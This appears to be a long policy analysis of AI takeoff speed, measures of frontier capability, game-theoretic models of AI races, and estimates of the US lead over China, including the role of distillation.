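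### Why the public measures give different impressions

METR also publishes the best-known public measure of speed, the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Understanding AI lists about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

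The horizon's doubling time was about six months between the first two models, a little under four months between o1 and GPT-5, and three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, half of METR's original headline estimate of seven months.

Steady progress multiplies time horizons but adds points to ECI scores, so the same progress can look explosive on one measure and unremarkable on the other. Someone who hears that the time-horizon record went from about six hours to 12 in two months, as it did with Opus 4.6, may well conclude that AI has taken off. If ECI had risen by its usual few points in that time, its chart would show a straight line. Steady doubling is also a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. Only a bend in the line on either measure would show that the doubling time had changed.

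Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains ECI, looked for such bends by fitting straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures, including ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

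The faster trend on ECI began in early 2024, well before AI could have done much of the work of AI research. A new method can evidently double the pace of progress without any self-sustaining feedback. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing the second acceleration METR found to such feedback, even though AI is a much more plausible cause this time.

In spring 2026, the trend in the public index had not steepened a second time. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing ECI trend. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

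METR's later result differs partly because it used Anthropic's version of the index, compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, and included three models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in documents for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes those newer models. Outsiders who watch only public releases may not see an acceleration until months after it begins.

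Time horizons can't settle the question either. As of August 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, so with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the best models would have passed 16 hours by the spring.

The long tasks make horizon estimates less certain even below the limit. METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. An error that large in one model's horizon is more than a doubling, so the three-month doubling time between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 could partly reflect measurement error.

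Both public measures also favour work that a computer can grade. AI companies put much of their effort into this kind of work, so scores may rise faster than AI's usefulness for other work. Scores can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't accelerated much, although AI has begun solving famous problems that mathematicians could not.

### Which doubling times the evidence supports

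Public evidence suggests that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every three to four months among models released from 2024 to early 2026. No public measurement yet supports a shorter doubling time. If METR is right about Anthropic, and time horizons have accelerated along with benchmark scores, the current doubling time for the company's models would be about half as long.

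| Doubling time for task length | Basis | A three-month error is worth a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | 1.3 |
| 3.5 months | Models from 2024 and 2025 | 1.8 |
| 1.75 months | METR's central estimate for Anthropic, applied to time horizons | 3.3 |
| 1 month | Conjecture about further acceleration | 8 |

Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the third row would go from 2.7 months down to 1.2, and the factor from about 2 up to about 6. Even the middle of that range depends on time horizons and Anthropic's index still rising together, which nobody has tested.

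A factor of 1.8 is already too large for a leader to ignore. If its models can do 18-hour jobs, a rival three months behind has models that can do only ten-hour ones. But the rival can often divide a long job into shorter ones and have people check that the results fit together, so the advantage is far too small to let one company dominate. Dominance would probably require capability to double much faster than anyone has measured, or the leader to have an edge in some especially dangerous skill.

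Many forecasters now expect much faster progress. In another post on the reaction to METR's report, Zvi says the AI Futures Project's forecasters all think an AI able to do every part of AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 percent. Christiano's timeline is similarly short. Zvi puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat under half.

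These forecasts don't provide much independent support for METR's finding, because the AI Futures Project names METR's report as the biggest reason for its revision. If Ord's 1.4 turned out to be closer to the truth, the project would have to undo some of that revision.

METR studied a single company, and what its result means for a lead depends on how fast the other companies are moving. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and a rival hasn't, Anthropic gains on that rival each month by as much progress as the rival makes in a month. If the rival has doubled its pace too, it can cover the same gap in index points in half the time. Anthropic could accurately measure its own acceleration and still misjudge its lead without the same measurement from inside its rivals.

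## When a wrong estimate changes who wins

Suppose a developer believes it is eight times as capable as its rival when it is only twice as capable. If being twice as capable is enough to win, the mistake may do it no harm. The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how a gap in capability changes the chance of winning, as well as on the size of the error. Economists and political scientists have built models of races that define this relationship explicitly.

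### From a gap to a chance of winning

Many of these models use a logistic curve. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that could each race to build superintelligence or pause. If both make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability, which combines computing power, research progress, economic size and similar factors. σ is the uncertainty about the technology, including whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. With no lead, each state has an even chance of winning. A lead equal to σ gives the front-runner a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3σ gives it 95 percent. The slightest lead almost guarantees victory when σ is tiny, while even a big lead leaves the odds close to even when σ is very large.

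The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so misjudging the gap by a given amount matters much more in a close race than in a lopsided one.

### Wrong about how far, or wrong about who

To illustrate the effect of speed, suppose that Δ counts doublings of capability and that σ is 1. A lead of L months is then worth L/D doublings, where D is the doubling time in months, and each of those doublings multiplies the front-runner's odds of winning by about 2.7. Both are assumptions, since Roussel and colleagues give Δ no particular unit and nobody has measured σ for AI.

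| Capability doubles every | Is 1 month ahead, believes it is 3 months ahead | Is 1 month behind, believes it is 1 month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 52% chance taken for 56% (4 points) | 48% chance taken for 52% (4 points) |
| 1 month | 73% taken for 95% (22 points) | 27% taken for 73% (46 points) |
| A quarter of a month | 98% taken for nearly 100% (2 points) | 2% taken for 98% (96 points) |

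Faster progress magnifies errors about who is ahead far more reliably than errors about the size of the lead. Both developers here misjudge the gap by two months, but one correctly believes it is ahead, while the other is wrong about who is ahead. When capability doubles once a year, both misjudge their chances of winning by about four percentage points. As progress speeds up, the real leader's error grows to about 23 points when capability doubles every 1.2 months, then shrinks because any lead is enough to win. The other developer's error keeps growing toward 100 points.

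A leader that overestimates the size of its lead can end up wrong about who is ahead if it acts on that estimate. Suppose it is one month ahead, thinks it is three months ahead and pauses for two. It expects to resume with a one-month lead but is one month behind. In a very fast race, the main thing a leader needs to know before pausing is whether the pause is shorter than its true lead.

A fast takeoff also makes it dangerous to rely on a single best guess of the lead. A developer that is equally likely to be three months ahead or one month behind has an average lead of one month. If capability doubles every year, the developer's chance of winning is 52 percent, whether calculated from the average lead or by averaging the chances for the two possibilities. If capability doubles four times a month, the average lead gives a 98 percent chance, but the true chance is 51 percent.

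These results hold only if the odds depend on the lead in doublings rather than months, and if σ stays the same when progress speeds up. If capability doubled 12 times as fast but σ also became 12 times as large, a one-month lead would give the same odds as before. That could happen if a fast takeoff came from unpredictable breakthroughs, which either side might make.

### When a front-runner prefers to stop

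Roussel and colleagues argue that a state can prefer to stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest, if it thinks losing control of one would be bad enough compared with winning the race. They are replying to critics of a moratorium, who often argue that no state would stop because its rival would continue and win.

In their model, a state that pauses makes its system completely safe, while one that races has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They chose 15 percent on the basis of expert surveys. Racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses. If the rival races, the front-runner prefers to pause when

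C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

C is the cost of a catastrophe, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. W is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, s is the racing winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ is the advantage gained by racing. As the front-runner's lead grows, 1 − P gets smaller, so it takes a less terrible catastrophe to make stopping worthwhile. The formula gives these thresholds when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, one of the values the researchers plot:

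| Front-runner's chance if both race | It pauses against a racing rival if C is at least | It pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 0 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A wrong estimate of the lead can change a state's decision. Suppose a state thinks a catastrophe would be six times as bad as a safe win would be good, and expects its rival to race. If it has a 73 percent chance of winning, it should pause, but if it wrongly believes the two are level, it will race and add to the danger.

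The opposite mistake leads a state to pause from a weak position. By the same formulas, a state that believes it has a 73 percent chance of winning expects that chance to fall to 38 percent if it pauses while its rival races. If the two are really level, its chance will be 18 percent, and if it is as far behind as it thought it was ahead, only 8 percent.

Depending on C and the gap, the model can have four outcomes: both states pause, both race, they do either depending on whether they trust each other, or the front-runner pauses even though the laggard races. With the table's settings, the last outcome occurs when the front-runner has an 88 percent chance of winning and C is 2. The front-runner still wins 62 percent of the time after pausing, so a state with a large lead can pause for safety without its rival's cooperation.

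Greater uncertainty about the technology makes states near parity more willing to stop. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for a state level with a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 2.2, because cutting corners improves its odds less.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the gap, but they conjecture that uncertainty about it would make a moratorium stable in more cases. That may be true of governments that know they are unsure, but a government that is confidently wrong will behave like any of the mistaken states above. They also model the race as a single choice, so a leader can't use the model to decide how many months to stop for.

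### Why decisive races are more dangerous

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let states choose any level of safety instead of just pausing or racing. Each state starts with some research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety, and the rest is its performance in the race. More safety lowers the chance of disaster if the state wins, but also lowers its chance of winning.

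The model uses the same logistic curve, with a parameter m (corresponding to 1/σ) for decisiveness, which is how strongly a small difference in performance changes the chance of winning. With a performance gap of 0.1, the leading state has a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5, 73 percent when m is 10 and over 99 percent when m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. If a small cut in safety raises that chance by one percentage point, the state has little reason to take the risk. If the same cut raises it by 40 points, the state has a much stronger reason, and so does its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states don't know their rivals' capabilities, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When states do know them, the proof covers only the two extremes of decisiveness.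 In simulations of that case, risk rises sharply at first and then falls slightly at very high decisiveness.

The most extreme case is an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (technical report 2013, journal article 2016). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to finish first, and the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that their own model gives the same results when decisiveness becomes infinite.

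In that limit, with two states that know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

leader's safety = gap/η

up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's safety is 1 − η times the leader's. η is enmity, meaning how much worse it is to see the rival win safely than to win safely oneself. It runs from 0 to 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. The difference between them is 0.45, so the leader spends exactly its lead on extra safety and has nothing to spare.

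This makes overestimating the lead disastrous. Suppose the leader thinks the gap is 0.50 and spends too much on safety as a result, while the laggard still chooses a safety level of 0.05. The laggard now wins, with a 95 percent chance of disaster. If the leader instead thinks the gap is 0.40, it spends too little on safety but still wins, and the chance of disaster rises only from 50 to 56 percent. This example strongly supports guarding a lead, but it depends on a race in which luck plays no part and a rival that takes almost no precautions. When luck matters, spending slightly too much on safety only makes defeat slightly more likely.

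This applies to a fast AI takeoff only if fast races are also decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect faster research progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that they could build a bomb soon. The United States then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

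In this example, progress became both faster and more predictable. AI progress could instead become faster without becoming more predictable, in which case an expected fast takeoff would be less decisive than the comparison suggests. But governments that wrongly think a small lead will settle the race will still cut corners, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid and certain progress.

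### Whether rivals should know the gap

Knowing exactly how far ahead or behind each side is does not necessarily make everyone safer. *Racing to the precipice* reports in its abstract the surprising finding that teams run greater risks when they know more about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that whether such knowledge makes a race safer depends on decisiveness, because revealing capabilities has two opposite effects.

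If the states discover that their capabilities are far apart, they have less reason to compete, because the laggard can't win by cutting corners and the leader doesn't need to. If they discover that they are close, each may cut safety drastically to get in front. In a highly decisive race, this danger outweighs the benefit of discovering a large gap, so keeping capabilities private is safer. Openness is safer when the race is less decisive. In one set of simulations with high enmity, private and open races are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6.

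The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and had hundreds of them as early as 1959. Americans learned the truth in 1961, when the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had underestimated its position and hurried to build missiles, and accurate information might have prevented some of the rush. But the underestimate can't fully explain the buildup, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead.

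The United States made the opposite mistake with satellites. Before October 1957 it underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The discovery that the two countries were close started a race.

In these models, each side makes one choice and cannot respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a race in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety also improves, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities can. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can therefore choose to pace itself purely out of self-interest, if it expects the other to do the same.

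If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a permanent shared slowdown. If it is moderate, racing and pacing can each be stable, and the firms' expectations decide which one they get. If it is high, pacing is stable, and racing no matter what the rival does is not. (These results assume that firms respond to the current position and not to the full history of the race.)

In the pacing case, a leader close enough to the safety line may even stop and let its rival catch up, because it expects both to keep to the pace of safety afterward. It must therefore judge the rival's intentions correctly, as well as the length of its lead. In one example, a leader that slows down against a rival that will always race earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing.

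Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. If the delay is six months and safety improves at half of racing speed, a cheating firm can gain the equivalent of three months of racing before its rival sees anything. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't erase that lead.

The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the danger. At high danger, pacing can hold through any delay, while at low danger it can't hold through even a short one. At moderate danger, it holds only up to a certain delay. Under the paper's formulas, with one set of its example values and a constant risk above the safety line, raising the risk by half makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long.

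The delay between building a model and releasing it matters more in a fast takeoff, because three months of racing then produces a much larger gap in capability. A firm that judges its rival by released models could therefore believe it is comfortably ahead when it is already far behind.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay, provided that rivals learn what they find. The warning that openness can be dangerous still applies when two companies are close and have no prospect of slowing together, because finding out how close they are may make them race harder. If they are already trying to pace themselves, each has more reason to keep doing so when it knows it would catch the other cheating. But openness only makes pacing possible and doesn't guarantee it. Even with short delays, both companies can end up racing because each expects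 the other to.

### Three developers in a takeoff

Gan also uses his model of an 18-month takeoff to work through a numerical example of a race between three developers. Each chooses how much computing power to use to make its systems more capable. Each can win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three.

| Rule or assumption | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
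|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows drastically | not given | 57% |
| A common limit that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| The best common limit for the developers as a group | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent and calculates the rest. In the table's results, when one developer alone cuts its research to the level of the best common limit, the other two slow only partly, so risk falls about 27 percent as much as it would if the limit bound all three.

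He starts from 75 percent because the AI Futures Project uses that figure, but he also tries 25 percent. At 25 percent, the best common limit reduces the risk to about 4 percent. Racing is still much more dangerous than coordination, but there is less danger for coordination to remove.

Arriving early matters little in his main case. A one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. A developer facing two rivals who are level with each other has about a 35 percent chance of winning if it is one month ahead of them and 32 percent if it is one month behind. Mistaking one position for the other therefore puts the estimate of its chance off by about three percentage points.

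That error would not get worse if capability doubled faster. Gan's odds depend on arrival dates, not on how much more capable the leader is, so a month's head start changes them by the same amount in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. This would be reasonable if customers could easily switch to a better model that arrived later, but less reasonable if the leader could use a brief but enormous capability advantage to keep others out.

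Misjudging how much a head start matters could do more harm than misjudging its length. If an extra month of lead counts half as much as in the main case, the developers slow down, the takeoff lasts about 29 months, and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it counts twice as much, they race as hard as the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent. Developers would make the same choices if they merely believed a head start mattered this much.

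A shorter takeoff also makes them race harder, even though the value of a head start stays the same. If a takeoff at the original research level would last nine months instead of 18, they put as much computing power into capability research as they can. If it would last 36 months, they put in 33 percent, compared with 50 percent in the main case. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. Gan assumes the same total danger for short and long takeoffs, so a short one has more danger in each month, and a month of delay does less good overall.

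Gan's result suggests that fast progress makes extra time less valuable, although people who want to slow down often say the opposite. The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research makes dangerous systems safer. If a pause also removed the risk from existing systems, the extra months of exposure would matter much less.

### What people do when they fall behind

All these models assume that the competitors calculate their best choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology.

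In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front when it ended won a prize.

The more often a player chose unsafe development, the greater the chance that a setback would wipe out their earnings if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. A player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds would face a risk of 5, 30 or 45 percent.

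Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate task didn't predict their choices either.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. A rival's unsafe choice multiplied a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about 1.8 when the two were level and the player had just played safe. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. When both had just played safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

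The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on what the player had just done. For players who had chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a larger lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers warn that these patterns came from exploring the data and don't establish cause and effect.

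If the effect is real, a leader that underestimates its lead could create danger even if it has not chosen to race. A company that wrongly thinks it is behind may take the same risks as one that is, and its rival may respond by taking more risks too, becoming the reckless competitor the company feared.

But the experiment can't show how strongly a laboratory or a government would react. A player risked only their own earnings for a few rounds, while an unsafe AI system could harm people who had no part in the race. Laboratories and governments also have boards, regulators, voters and years of dealings with their rivals, any of which could restrain them or push them harder.

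The players could also see exactly where both sides stood. A closer test of the danger of misjudging a lead would show each player only a rough estimate of the rival's position, and compare players who wrongly thought they were behind with those who knew they were ahead.

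## How well a leader can know its margin, and what slowing costs

AI developers and governments have only rough estimates of each other's position. Outsiders have measured America's lead over China more often than any other lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that the biggest disagreement in AI security was over how quickly China was catching up, and that some people doubted whether good test scores showed China could compete at the frontier.

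### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI compares the release dates of American and Chinese models with similar scores on its Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A leader that relied on the average would have overestimated its lead by three months when the gap was smallest and underestimated it by seven months when the gap was largest.

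Release dates leave out models that companies are using but haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI therefore adds about two months to the American lead, based on the analyst's personal estimate.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, started from computing power instead. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. The institute estimates, based on how capability has risen with computing power in the past, that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The estimate excludes the effect of copying, so it does not measure the actual lead.

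According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index suggests that the United States has hardly any lead over China. *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*, in The News International, reports that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead by March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The gap on Arena was 17 percent in 2023, according to War on the Rocks.

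The percentage lead is misleading. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the two scores as 1,503 and 1,464. On an Elo scale like the one used in chess, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the lead from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent. Neither the preference rate nor the percentage lead shows how many months China needs to catch up.

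| Source of estimate | American lead | Date | Method | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average | 2023 to 2025 | Release dates of models with similar index scores | Unreleased models |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | December 2026 | Epoch's average plus two months | The two months are a personal judgment |
| Institute for Progress | 13 months without copying | 2026 | A 16-fold advantage in computing power | Copying, and any difference in research skill |
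| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | 2026 | Open-weight models matched with earlier closed ones | Models that nobody outside can download |
| Stanford AI Index | 2.7 percent | March 2026 | Votes between pairs of answers | Time, and tasks too hard for voters to judge |

### What makes an estimate wrong

The choice of benchmark can change the estimate of a lead by months. In July 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used two indexes to measure how far the model was behind the American frontier. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and about five months behind on Epoch's. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that the gap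 between the US and China varied almost fivefold depending on the measure.

Tests with published questions also tend to understate how far behind Chinese models are. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks the developers are teaching to the test, possibly without realising it. Copying a stronger model can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho shows that training on a stronger model's answers took several times less computing power than usual on one science test, but hundreds of times less, or better, on a mathematics test. A follower that has copied a lot may therefore be much closer to the leader on some tests than on others.

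Even the same index can give a different gap after its operators revise it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that by November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, so the 15 extra points don't measure how much further China fell behind.

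A lead in overall capability also doesn't mean an equal lead in every skill. K3 was at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, which speeds up research, but it trailed a seven-month-old American model on hard mathematics. Heffernan reports that a joint US-UK assessment found K3 well behind the latest American models in cyber skills. A government worried about cyberattacks and a company worried about automated research would therefore need different estimates of the lead. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That is also the skill AI systems would need most to help build their successors.

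Secrecy affects a developer's estimate of its lead differently from an outsider's. A developer that compares its best internal model with a rival's best public one will overestimate its lead by as long as the rival has been holding a better model back. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. A competitor that judged its own position by Anthropic's public models during those weeks would have been wrong. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can exploit this kind of delay to cheat.

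Most published estimates are also backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. A leader that wants to stop needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. Scaling01 projected that Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai would match Mythos Preview in late December, more than eight months after its April launch. The plausible range was about six and a half to twelve and a half months after launch. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expected a Chinese model of that standard in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If either forecast is right, a leader that had stopped in April and relied on the backward-looking estimate of five months would have expected its rivals to catch up by mid-September, at least three months too soon.

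People also disagree about whether the lead is shrinking. Scaling01 projected from trend lines that Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January 2026. But it also estimates that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. Either the frontier was moving unusually fast in 2026, or the uneven timing of releases makes one of the two measures of the gap unreliable.

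### Gaps between American companies

The leads between American companies are even shorter, and can be smaller than the error in measuring them. In late 2025, three companies released flagship models within 23 days of one another. The last column of the table shows the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each model, converted into months at 14 points a year.

| Model | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range | Width of range |
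|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November | 154.0 | 151.5 to 159.4 | 6.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November | 149.9 | 146.7 to 152.5 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December | 152.0 | 148.8 to 157.2 | 7.2 months |

By the central scores, Google was 1.7 months ahead of OpenAI and 3.5 months ahead of Anthropic, but all three ranges overlap. The models were scored on many of the same tests, so some errors probably cancel in the comparison. Even so, the scores are weak evidence that Google was ahead of OpenAI at all, and they don't cover what either company had in its laboratory.

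Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to about 1.6 points on this scale. If the delay had dropped Anthropic out of first place, the public index might not have shown it, and misjudging who is ahead does more harm in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

A company can also be behind China while its country is ahead. On the Artificial Analysis index in July, Google trailed the best Chinese models, although OpenAI and Anthropic did not. If Google had used the average American lead to decide how long it could stop, it would have relied on a lead that only its American competitors had.

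### Drafting

A leader that pauses for a month loses a full month of its lead only if the follower keeps moving at the same speed, and a follower that relies on the leader may not.

ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following closely "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, where there is less wind. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and learn from published research, gossip or theft. They can also wait for prices to fall. Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and simulated training tasks, which sellers often offer much more cheaply a few months later.

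Distillation saves the most effort where the leader had to learn by trial and error, because a follower can train on the finished solutions instead. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on trial-and-error techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

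The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that Chinese developers would otherwise be behind. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent if each doubling of a computing advantage is worth 3.25 months. A 16-fold advantage would then be worth 13 months and a fourfold one 6.5. Ho also thinks distillation probably saves a follower several times its computing power, though not ten times. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

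The evidence behind these estimates is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that training on another model's outputs is difficult, and that some "teacher" models unexpectedly make the student worse. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If Chinese developers are better than American ones at using scarce chips, that would also explain why they are less than 13 months behind, and they would keep that advantage if America slowed down. Ho doubts this explanation because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and American companies have more of it.

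ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only part of it.

Suppose American developers stop completely but leave their current models on sale. By the institute's figures, Chinese developers would draw level after about 6.5 months. If copying can never take a student past its teacher, they would then be stuck until their own research, which is 13 months behind, reached the same level unaided. The Americans would have used up their lead in 6.5 months, but nobody would overtake them for another 6.5. (If copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, as in Gan's model, drawing level would take longer too.)

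Some people in China share this view of copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet it cites, he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. Another outlet said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. On the American side, mtslive argues in *America First* that companies dependent on frontier models won't necessarily take over if those models stop improving.

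The weak point is the assumption that a student can't pass its teacher. Once a developer has a model as good as the leader's, it can use that model to help with research and spend its computing power on improving the model instead of catching up. Ho notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Chinese developers might then pass the leader well before the 13 months were up.

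### Limiting computing power or automated research

Some safety rules would use up hardly any of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists several proposed rules, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and describes them as relatively cheap. Losing some of the lead is a much greater concern with policies that slow development itself.

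ChinaTalk considers limits on what developers can use, such as a cap on computing power or on AI systems doing AI research. It thinks America would probably keep part of its lead, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of computing power sets a developer back less than one might expect. The table converts at 3.25 months per doubling and assumes that distillation stays worth 6.5 months.

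| Share of computing power American developers give up | Delay to their progress | Lead left, starting from 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 month | 5.5 months |
| 50% | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | None |

American developers could give up half their computing power and still be ahead, but they would gain only 3.3 months for safety work, because the delay to their progress equals the lead they lose. To get more than a month of delay for each month of lead, they would need Chinese developers to slow down as well, which is why drafting matters so much to ChinaTalk's conclusion. If every two months of American delay held China back by one, a 3.3-month delay would shorten the lead by only about 1.6 months.

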